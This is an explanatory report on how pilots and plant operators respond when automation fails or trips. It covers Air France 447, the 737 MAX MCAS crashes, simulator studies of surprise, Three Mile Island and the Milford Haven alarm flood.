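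## Why did the crew of Air France 447 lose control after the autopilot disconnected?

The crew lost control because the pilot flying pulled the nose up too far after the autopilot disconnected, and none of the three pilots recognised the stall that followed. Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty, they knew at once that the automation had stopped, because an alarm sounded. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the displays showed the wrong speeds for about a minute at most. The Airbus A330 hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

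The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The BEA could not explain the crash until search teams recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, from a depth of 3,900 metres.

### Stalls, airspeed probes and control laws

The angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it gets too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is called a stall, and it can happen even with the engines at full power. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack.

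As an aircraft slows, it needs a larger angle of attack to hold its height. An A330 in cruise can increase its angle of attack by only about 1.5 degrees before the stall warning sounds. Holding height takes about one more degree for every 25 knots of speed lost, so the warning sounds roughly 40 knots below cruising speed.

The aircraft measures its speed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face forward into the airflow. Computers compare the pressure of the air rammed into each tube with the pressure of the surrounding air, and a bigger difference means a higher speed. When ice crystals clog a tube faster than its heater can melt them, the measured difference shrinks and the displayed speed drops sharply, even though the aircraft hasn't slowed down. In one BEA example, a blockage takes the displayed speed from 272 knots to 97 and makes the altimeter read about 300 feet too low. Such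 blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

Pilots of an A330 steer with a small sidestick, and computers turn its movements into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the computers detect that the measured speeds are unreliable, they switch to an alternate law without this protection. The pilot can then stall the aircraft and has to rely on a warning, in which a synthetic voice repeats "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket.

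The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over three jobs almost at once: steering the aircraft, controlling its thrust and keeping it from stalling. Only the autopilot's disconnection set off an alarm they could hardly miss. The main signs that the stall protection had gone were a line of text among other messages and some small symbols on the flight displays.

### From the disconnection to the sea

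The captain had gone to rest at about 2 h 02, leaving two copilots in charge as the aircraft approached a band of storms near the equator at 35,000 feet. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The copilot in the left seat was 37 and had 4,479 hours on those types, but the captain had implicitly made the younger man his deputy. The captain gave them no specific instructions for the storms. The pilot flying had wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

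The times below are in UTC and come from the BEA, rounded where the flight recorders give only an approximate moment.

| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 10 min 05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects; control law changes; the pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2 h 10 min 10 | 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later |
| 2 h 10 min 16 | 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
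| 2 h 10 min 36 | 31 | Left speed display correct again, at 223 knots; aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2 h 10 min 51 | 46 | Stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds; the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 2 h 11 min 06 | 61 | All three speed displays correct, at 185 knots |
| 2 h 11 min 42 | 97 | Captain returns; stall warning stops a few seconds later |
| 2 h 12 min 17 | 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose; stall warning returns |
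| 2 h 14 min 28 | 263 | Aircraft hits the sea, falling at about 200 kilometres an hour |

The first pull was large. The nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and at its fastest the aircraft climbed 7,000 feet a minute. At that height the engines have little power to spare, so an aircraft can climb so steeply only by giving up speed. If the thrust exactly balances the drag, an aircraft that starts at speed $v_1$ and climbs a height $h$ ends up at

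$$v_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 - 2gh}$$

Air France 447 was moving through the air at about 237 metres a second when it climbed about 3,000 feet (914 metres). The climb alone would have slowed it to about 196 metres a second, a loss of more than a sixth, and it slowed further because drag exceeded thrust. The displayed speed, which also falls as the air gets thinner, dropped from about 275 knots to 185.

The BEA calculated that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its height and pitch would hardly have changed. The probes would have cleared by themselves. A driver's time budget depends on the distance to an obstacle, but the crew of Air France 447 faced a deadline only because the pilot climbed. In less than a minute, the climb took the aircraft outside the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly.

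The crew nearly avoided losing control. The copilot in the left seat noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. Two seconds before the long stall warning began, the nose was about six degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack was just under five degrees. He then pulled up again.

When the captain came back, the aircraft was near the altitude where he had left it, but it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. By 2 h 12 it had fallen through 31,500 feet, and the investigators thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

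### Why nobody recognised the stall

A computer check designed to detect several blocked probes had triggered the change of control law, but no display told the crew that the probes were blocked. The screen that lists faults showed only the consequences: autopilot off, automatic thrust off, protections lost. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which might have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The messages changed quickly, and the copilot in the left seat read them out in a disorganised way when he should also have been watching the flight path.

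He switched the right-hand display to a different source of speed data, apparently to give his colleague a good reading. But the original source was about to recover and the new one was still faulty, so the pilot flying saw a wrong speed for longer.

Noise was another obstacle. The alert that sounds when the aircraft leaves its selected height played for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Four seconds before that warning, one of the pilots pressed the lit button beside the one that cancels the alert, possibly meaning to stop the noise. Studies that the BEA cites found that busy people tend to trust their eyes when what they see conflicts with what they hear, and may not notice the sound at all.

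The flight director gave the pilot flying misleading guidance. Its green bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and reappeared when two of them matched. Before the fault, the bars had guided him to hold his altitude, but they came back in a mode that kept whatever climb rate the aircraft had at that moment, first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. A pilot who followed them during the stall warning would have kept the nose up at about 12.5 degrees. Nobody called out the change of mode, much as nobody in the Asiana crew noticed the autothrottle switch to HOLD. The investigators thought he probably tried to follow the bars but could not establish that he did.

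The pilot flying may also have remembered the stall procedure for take-off, which called for full thrust and a pitch of 12.5 degrees. This is close to what he did. The procedure can work at low altitude, where the engines have plenty of power in reserve, but at 38,000 feet they could not accelerate the aircraft against the drag of a stalled wing. He asked whether the thrust levers were really at maximum, apparently unable to understand why nothing was improving.

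Some of his other actions suggest that he feared flying too fast. About 50 seconds into the long warning, he said he had the impression that they had speed, pulled the thrust back to idle, and a few seconds later tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but some of the pilots' training material also described shaking as a sign of excessive speed. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law. The other copilot had read out the change of law, but nobody knows whether the pilot flying understood what it meant.

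The stall warning behaved in a way that could confuse anyone. Airbus had designed it to ignore the sensors that measure the angle of attack whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, because those sensors are unreliable in very slow air and might cause false alarms. Deep in the stall, seconds after the captain entered the cockpit, the measured speed fell below this limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. At least twice, he then pulled up and the warning stopped again.

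The blocked probes had also cut short the earliest stall warnings. The angle of attack at which the warning sounds depends on speed, and the false low speed readings raised it to about 10 degrees. With correct readings, the first warning would have lasted about five seconds, and another would have followed soon after. The crew instead heard two fragments, which were easy to dismiss as false alarms.

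Neither copilot called for the Airbus and Air France procedure for unreliable airspeed. It tells pilots to switch off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, then set a known pitch and thrust. Following it would have removed the flight director's misleading bars and kept the nose down. All three pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous year, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed without any fault messages. The crews in the earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied did not apply it either.

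### A surprise shared by two pilots

Startle is the body's automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise, and it passes within seconds. People feel surprise when events contradict their expectations, and it can last until they find an explanation that fits. The BEA uses "startle effect" loosely for both. Startle could explain the first abrupt movement of the stick, but it is a poor explanation for what the pilots did a minute later, when they still couldn't explain what was happening.

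The first pull may have been a sensible response to a false reading. The blocked probe made the right-hand altimeter reading drop by about 330 feet, so the pilot may have thought the aircraft had sunk and tried to regain the height. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling, and considered this one of the most perplexing parts of the case, according to *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012). Their possible explanations included his earlier wish to climb, a fixation on keeping the wings level, and being too overloaded to fly and think at once.

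The surprise also disrupted the copilots' teamwork. Each concentrated on his own problem, and neither said what he was trying to do. The sidesticks made this worse because a pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his. At one point the left-seat copilot took control without saying why, and his colleague took it back almost immediately, also without explanation.

The more experienced copilot was formally subordinate to the captain's deputy, but he took the lead and told him to descend. His instructions were too vague, because he never named a pitch or altitude to aim for. His taking the lead does not fit well with a suggestion experts have made since the crash, reported in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), that copilots often hesitate to contradict their superiors in an emergency.

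### When control and diagnosis fail together

The BEA's conclusion applies well beyond this crew. Aviation authorities had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, one step below "hazardous". They assumed that pilots would first keep the aircraft steady using basic skills, then identify the problem, find the right procedure and follow it. But a procedure helps only if the crew know which one they need. Air France 447's crew lost control first, which left them unable to work out what was wrong. Trying to work it out also took their attention away from flying.

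In the BEA's words, the safety model is then in "common failure mode". Engineers use a similar phrase for backups that share a weakness, like two pumps that run on the same power supply. The arithmetic shows why this matters. The chance that a crew fails at both control and diagnosis is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{control fails}) \times P(\text{diagnosis fails} \mid \text{control fails})$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that crews lose control in 1 in 100 airspeed failures and misdiagnose the fault in 1 in 10. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 1 in 1,000 failures. If crews who lose control misdiagnose the fault 90% of the time, both happen in about 1 in 110.

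One accident cannot show the real numbers. The earlier crews who did not apply the procedure still kept their aircraft under control. This is probably why the problem went unnoticed for so long, since not using the procedure seemed to do no harm.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, disagreed that the failure deserved a higher rating. After the accident, its test pilots tried several blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Their test is good evidence that a prepared pilot can handle the aircraft in this state, but much weaker evidence about the pilot in the BEA's argument, who is flying at night in cloud and doesn't expect a failure.

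Rosenkrans reports that Jean-Paul Troadec, then the BEA's director, told other investigators the accident had taught them that crews do not always apply procedures or perceive warnings.

### Pilots, training, probes or warnings?

The case for blaming the pilots is that the aircraft responded correctly to the stick and would have stayed near its altitude if nobody had pulled back. But their actions need further explanation if another crew would have done the same, a question the BEA asked about each action.

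| What the crew did | Would other crews probably do the same? |
|---|---|
| Felt surprise when the autopilot disconnected | Yes, any crew would |
| Did not use the airspeed procedure | Yes, earlier crews had not used it |
| Dismissed the first short stall warnings | Yes, earlier crews had also doubted them |
| Pulled up sharply at first | Possibly; another airline's pilots did so in 2003 |
| Kept raising the nose | Unclear; the investigators could not explain it |
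| Did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning | Quite possibly; training and warning design did not make the right response reliable |

Average pilots would probably have reduced the risk, but much of it would have remained. The sustained pull on the sidestick is the hardest error to attribute to anyone but the pilots, and without it the other errors would not have mattered.

Different training could plausibly have changed the outcome. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised approaches to a stall at around 10,000 feet, in sessions where they expected the warning and had a response ready. Such exercises teach the control movements but give pilots no practice at responding to a surprise. After the accident, Air France added a session on unreliable airspeed readings that included high-altitude flight in alternate law.

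Blocked probes started the sequence. Rosenkrans writes that the final report did not count the blockage as a causal factor, but the BEA lists it first among the events that led to the accident. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace that probe model because of earlier icing, and Air France fitted the new model to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. The new model may not have been enough, since regulators soon allowed it in only one of the three probe positions on each aircraft. Better probes would have made the failure rarer, but crews would have been no better at handling it.

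The stall warning's on-and-off behaviour began only after it had sounded for 54 seconds without an effective response, so it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled. It may well have deprived the captain of his best clue to what was happening. The lack of a message naming the fault and the return of the flight director could have affected the first minute, when recovery was still easy. Among its 41 recommendations, the BEA asked EASA to consider a dedicated warning for this fault, to review the flight director's behaviour and the stall warning's cut-off at 60 knots, and to assess with the FAA whether cockpits should display the angle of attack.

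### The court rulings

French judges have disagreed for years about whether mistakes by Airbus and Air France caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, and an appeal panel sent it to trial in May 2021, according to a list of dates from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). In April 2023 a criminal court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

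On 21 May 2026, after prosecutors appealed, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum, and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Its summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four against Airbus:

- It did not provide an early message explaining the origin of the failure.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, which is about where it was when the captain returned.
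- It underrated the failure as "major". A higher rating, in the court's view, would have allowed regulators to require better training and to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the risk.

The court found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately for this situation and had not made proper use of reports from crews who encountered the same icing in 2008 and 2009. It said each fault had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the deaths.

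The judges rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that they did not rule out such errors, but thought the crew had not been prepared for an "extremely complex failure". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them". She criticised the lower court for ignoring the chain of causes in which the pilots acted.

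The BEA, which does not assign blame, had described the failure as a "simple" loss of three sources of airspeed, putting the word in quotation marks. The fault was simple to anyone who knew what it was, but complex for two pilots facing a stream of messages and alarms that did not identify it.

The ruling's finding that the companies were at fault is better supported than its finding that those faults certainly caused the crash. A clear message, or practice at high altitude, would have improved the crew's chances, probably by a lot. Whether either would have saved the flight depends on whether the pilot flying would have stopped pulling back on the stick, and the investigators never established why he pulled for so long.

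Airbus (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. It argued that the conviction contradicted the prosecutors' own submissions and the earlier dismissal and acquittal. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that Air France also said it would appeal, and pointed out that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. The appeals appear to be pending.

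## How often do pilots handle sudden failures correctly?

Nobody knows the overall rate. Airline crews probably keep the aircraft under control after nearly every sudden failure, but they follow the written procedure much less often. Accidents are a misleading guide to both rates because they are documented in much more detail than failures that end safely. Investigators spent three years on Air France 447 and published more than 200 pages, while a crew that loses the same instruments and lands safely may leave only a short report.

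Crashes alone don't show how often crews respond badly to failures. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 crews meet a failure, 100 of them (10%) respond badly, and one of those 100 crashes. A study of only the crash would find a bad response in every case it examined, while a count of crashes would suggest that 999 of the 1,000 crews did well.

Research has not established how often pilots handle sudden failures correctly. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged a formal meta-analysis of the field impossible and found a gap in how researchers measure the way airline crews cope with unexpected events. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) note that automation seems to surprise pilots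 quite often in ordinary operations, and that most of these surprises have no consequences.

### The crews who lost their airspeed and survived

The BEA looked at crews who had survived the kind of airspeed failure that began the loss of Air France 447. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two airspeed probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. The stall warning sounded briefly in six of them, and Airbus linked three of those warnings to the crew's control movements.

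The BEA studied 13 airspeed failures for which it had both crew reports and flight data. All 13 aircraft stayed within their limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The pilots mostly held a normal cruise attitude. In five cases they chose to descend after a stall warning, once by 3,500 feet. Descending gives the aircraft more margin above a stall, but the crew of Air France 447 climbed.

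None of the 13 crews showed any sign of using the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The flight directors came back in every case, so nobody had switched them off as the procedure requires. Nobody tried to set the recommended pitch of five degrees. In five cases the engines stayed locked at their last thrust setting for more than a minute, although the procedure calls for pilots to adjust it promptly.

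Four crews did not identify the problem. Two of them thought the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Crew accounts from 17 similar events, only two of which were among the 13, help explain why the other two crews missed it. Some pilots struggled to choose a procedure with so many warnings on the screen. Others were certain that the speeds were false, and thought the procedure titled "unreliable airspeed" was for crews who were unsure. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they were seeing.

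All 13 crews succeeded by one standard and failed by another. Some may also have been lucky. Seven crews switched the autopilot back on during the failure, two of them while the computers were using two speeds that agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that the autopilot could then move the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed.

An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in November 2003, though the flight would count as a success if only crashes counted as failures. The BEA left it out of the 13 incidents because it had no report from the crew. After ice blocked at least two probes at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back on their sticks. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees, more than twice the highest value in the six incidents with stall warnings. But they pushed the nose down hard when the stall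 warning sounded, and over four minutes their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Sixteen safe flights are also weaker evidence than they look. If the failure destroyed one aircraft in ten, the chance of 16 safe flights in a row would still be

$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

or almost one in five. Adding Air France 447 makes one loss in 17, or about 6%, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29%. Incidents that nobody reported to Airbus would pull the estimate down. There may have been plenty of them, since 12 of the 16 reports date from the last 15 months of the period and Airbus could not explain the increase.

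On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, the European regulator, EASA, wrote that a detailed review of these incidents with Airbus had not changed its view, and it kept the failure's rating at "major". The rating depended on airlines training their crews in the procedure, but hardly any of the crews in the BEA's studies had used it.

### What surprise does to a practised response

Simulators avoid the selection problem, because researchers see every attempt. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form that airline training uses, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Airlines that test their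 crews only with familiar drills will therefore record a success rate close to 100%, which is a poor guide to how those crews would handle a real failure.

Landman and colleagues measured how surprise affects recovery from a stall. Twenty airline pilots first practised eight recoveries in a simulator, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, caused by a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In one condition, the pilots knew the stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, and just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to rate their nausea on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots faced the surprise stall first.

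| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the nose down before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Disconnected the automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down firmly enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to respond | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

Surprise made 14 of the 20 pilots worse at following the recovery steps and made none of them better. But all 20 recovered both times without coming near a safety limit, and they lost an average of only 185 feet more altitude when surprised.

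Looking away from the instruments probably explains part of the slower response and may explain some of the errors that followed. The simulated stall made one wing drop if the pilot didn't stop it in time, and a pilot who looked up late and corrected the roll before pushing the nose down failed the test. Landman and colleagues also did not train the pilots to full proficiency, and they accept that better-trained pilots might resist surprise. However, these pilots had practised stall recoveries only minutes earlier and knew they were in no danger, two advantages that a pilot on a night flight lacks.

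### Flying by hand and thinking by hand

Surprise affects how pilots use skills they still have. A later simulator experiment suggests that Bainbridge was more right about the erosion of thinking skills than of manual skills.

Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with different amounts of automation. Only two ever practised with all of it switched off, yet the group controlled the aircraft well that way. With everything off, they left their course during the arrival in one of 48 assignments and strayed more than 10 knots from the required speed in seven. They strayed that far in four with full automation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

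The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

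The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have told the pilots about them.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Blocked airspeed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Avoided the consequence | 4 | 10 | 1 |

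The consequence in the first two cases was that the plane left its assigned altitude or heading. In the third, it slowed until the stall warning sounded. When the probes were blocked, nearly every pilot noticed and identified the problem, but nearly all still flew close to a stall. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

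These figures come from test conditions harsher than airline flying. The second pilot was working for the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real colleague might have pointed out the falling speed. The probes also stayed blocked, unlike most iced probes in flight.

The researchers asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight had more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (a strong correlation of 0.76). With 16 pilots this is only suggestive, and those whose minds wandered more may be less attentive in general. But it fits the idea that pilots lose their thinking skills if they don't follow what the automation is doing.

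### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have no reliable success rate to work from, so they have to assume one. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond in the 737 MAX were badly wrong for two crews. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but it started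 again five seconds later if the reading was still high. On both flights the left sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on one and 59 on the other.

The crew had to realise that MCAS was doing the wrong thing and take control away from it, which is harder than taking over from an autopilot that disconnects with a warning.

In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators list four things that Boeing assumed about pilots when it assessed this hazard:

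- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement, and could counter it with the normal controls and no special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based partly on these assumptions, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the rating that Airbus had given to the loss of airspeed. That rating determined how much protection the design needed.

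Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. In the real failure, the false sensor reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit did not match. Boeing had therefore tested only whether pilots could recognise the fault when nothing else was happening, much like the familiar drills in Casner's experiment.

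Three crews experienced the full failure. Lion Air pilots flying the same aircraft on its previous flight countered several automatic trim movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew then flew to their destination using manual trim.

The next crew countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes but could not keep up with the last few. They repeatedly relieved the force on the controls, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but this did not remove the fault. The Ethiopian captain first trimmed against the movement about 12 seconds after it began, and he only partly corrected it. His crew then apparently used the trim cutoff switches, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to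 keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Part of the problem is that "immediate" has no number attached, so no test can show that the assumption is false. The Ethiopian captain's 12 seconds would be quick for an engineer diagnosing a fault but slow for a driver braking. Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and then started again, so it probably looked less like the fault they had learned about.

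One of the three crews recovered, but that isn't a success rate either, because other recoveries may have gone unnoticed. The captain who landed safely told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. If the next flight had also landed, the recovery might have remained an entry in a maintenance log.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers who assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure to consider every alert that would accompany it. It also wanted validated methods for testing such assumptions, and displays that show pilots the most urgent action first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and 17 years later the NTSB was still asking for better tools. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and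 stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' own actions. Its findings therefore show that the assumption of a correct response failed, but not how often other crews would have responded incorrectly to the same alerts.

### Why there is no single success rate

How often pilots succeed can depend heavily on how success is defined. In the 747 experiment, almost every pilot diagnosed the blocked airspeed probes, but almost none kept the aircraft clear of a stall warning. The rate also depends on whether the pilot expects the failure and whether other alarms accompany it. Designers can measure how pilots do under any one of these conditions, but they cannot average the results into an overall rate without knowing how often each condition occurs in service.

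Measured rates of correct handling also go out of date. Hancock and colleagues predict that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. The next failure will then be less like past ones, and fewer pilots will have experienced anything similar.

For loss of airspeed in cruise, the best-documented case, a crew's chance of surviving is probably above 90%, though the data are also consistent with a figure nearer 70%. Even a rate above 90% may not be enough. Airbus learned of nine such incidents in 2008. If nine happened every year and crews survived 16 of every 17 (about 94%), an aircraft would crash about every two years.

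## How do plant operators cope with automatic trips and alarm floods?

Plant operators usually manage a routine trip well, but they do much worse when the trip masks a second fault. A trip is the automatic shutdown of a plant or machine when it reaches a safety limit. It moves the system to a safer state before people have to do anything, unlike the failures that faced the A330 and 737 MAX crews. But a plant that has just shut down is abnormal in hundreds of ways at once, so operators often have to start responding during a flood of alarms.

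### What a trip leaves for people to do

When a nuclear reactor trips, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before the trip, which is enough to destroy the core if nothing carries it away. In a refinery, a trip cuts off the feed and the heating but leaves vessels full of hot, flammable liquid under pressure.

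Operators first confirm that the automatic steps worked, for example that the rods are in and the emergency pumps are running. Then they have to find out what caused the trip and keep the plant cool and stable for hours, perhaps with some equipment broken. Finding the cause can be the hardest part, because many symptoms are the same whatever set off the trip.

Some of the problems operators face after a trip often exist before it. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of real events at nuclear plants identified 270 human errors. Errors made earlier, in design, maintenance or operation, were four times as common as errors made during the response.

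### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor tripped a few seconds later. All of this was normal. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it.

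| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but stays open |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency feedwater pumps are running, but misses two lights showing that closed valves are blocking the water |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
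| About 4.5 minutes | An operator cuts it to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5.5 minutes | Water in the reactor's cooling system starts to boil |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds and opens the closed feedwater valves |
| About 11 minutes | An alarm signals water in the sump of the reactor building |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The operators stop the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| 142 minutes | The operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
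| About 200 minutes | The operators turn emergency cooling fully back on, but only for 18 minutes |

A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the relief valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light was working correctly, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. A high level normally meant that the system had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. But steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank, so the level rose while the system emptied. The pressure was falling at the same time, which should have suggested a leak.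 A plant manager who arrived 45 minutes into the accident later testified that he had never seen a high level and low pressure together.

Including water that the operators drained off on purpose, about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The automatic system responded correctly by supplying water at three times that rate, but the operators, who were supposed to be its backup, cut the flow to less than a third of the loss. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if nobody had cut the emergency cooling.

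More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit even before the accident. The operators had also learned to discount high temperatures in the pipe below the relief valve, one of the best clues that the valve was open. A procedure said that 200°F there meant an open valve, but the pipe had been reading about 198°F for some time because of a small leak. When the temperature went well above 200°F, they thought the heat was left over from the valve's brief opening.

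Nobody is sure who worked out that the valve was open. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked about the backup valve on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. An operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. In two of these three accounts, the idea came from someone outside the crew that had spent the previous two hours explaining away the evidence.

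Some investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not consider their error the fundamental cause. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which had been running at only 9% power, was undamaged. That two crews at different plants made the same mistake supports the Commission's view and suggests that their training and instruments were at fault.

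### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire in one of them. Staff shut down most of the plant except the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol, and operators spent about five hours trying to keep it running. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of its vessels was stuck shut, so the vessel filled up and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. A drum that catches liquid before the flare also overfilled, and a corroded pipe leading out of it broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people had minor injuries.

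In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms they missed included one for the high level in the flare drum, which had come on about 25 minutes before the explosion. Most of the unit's alarms had a high priority, so the priority label did not help the operators pick out the flare drum alarm.

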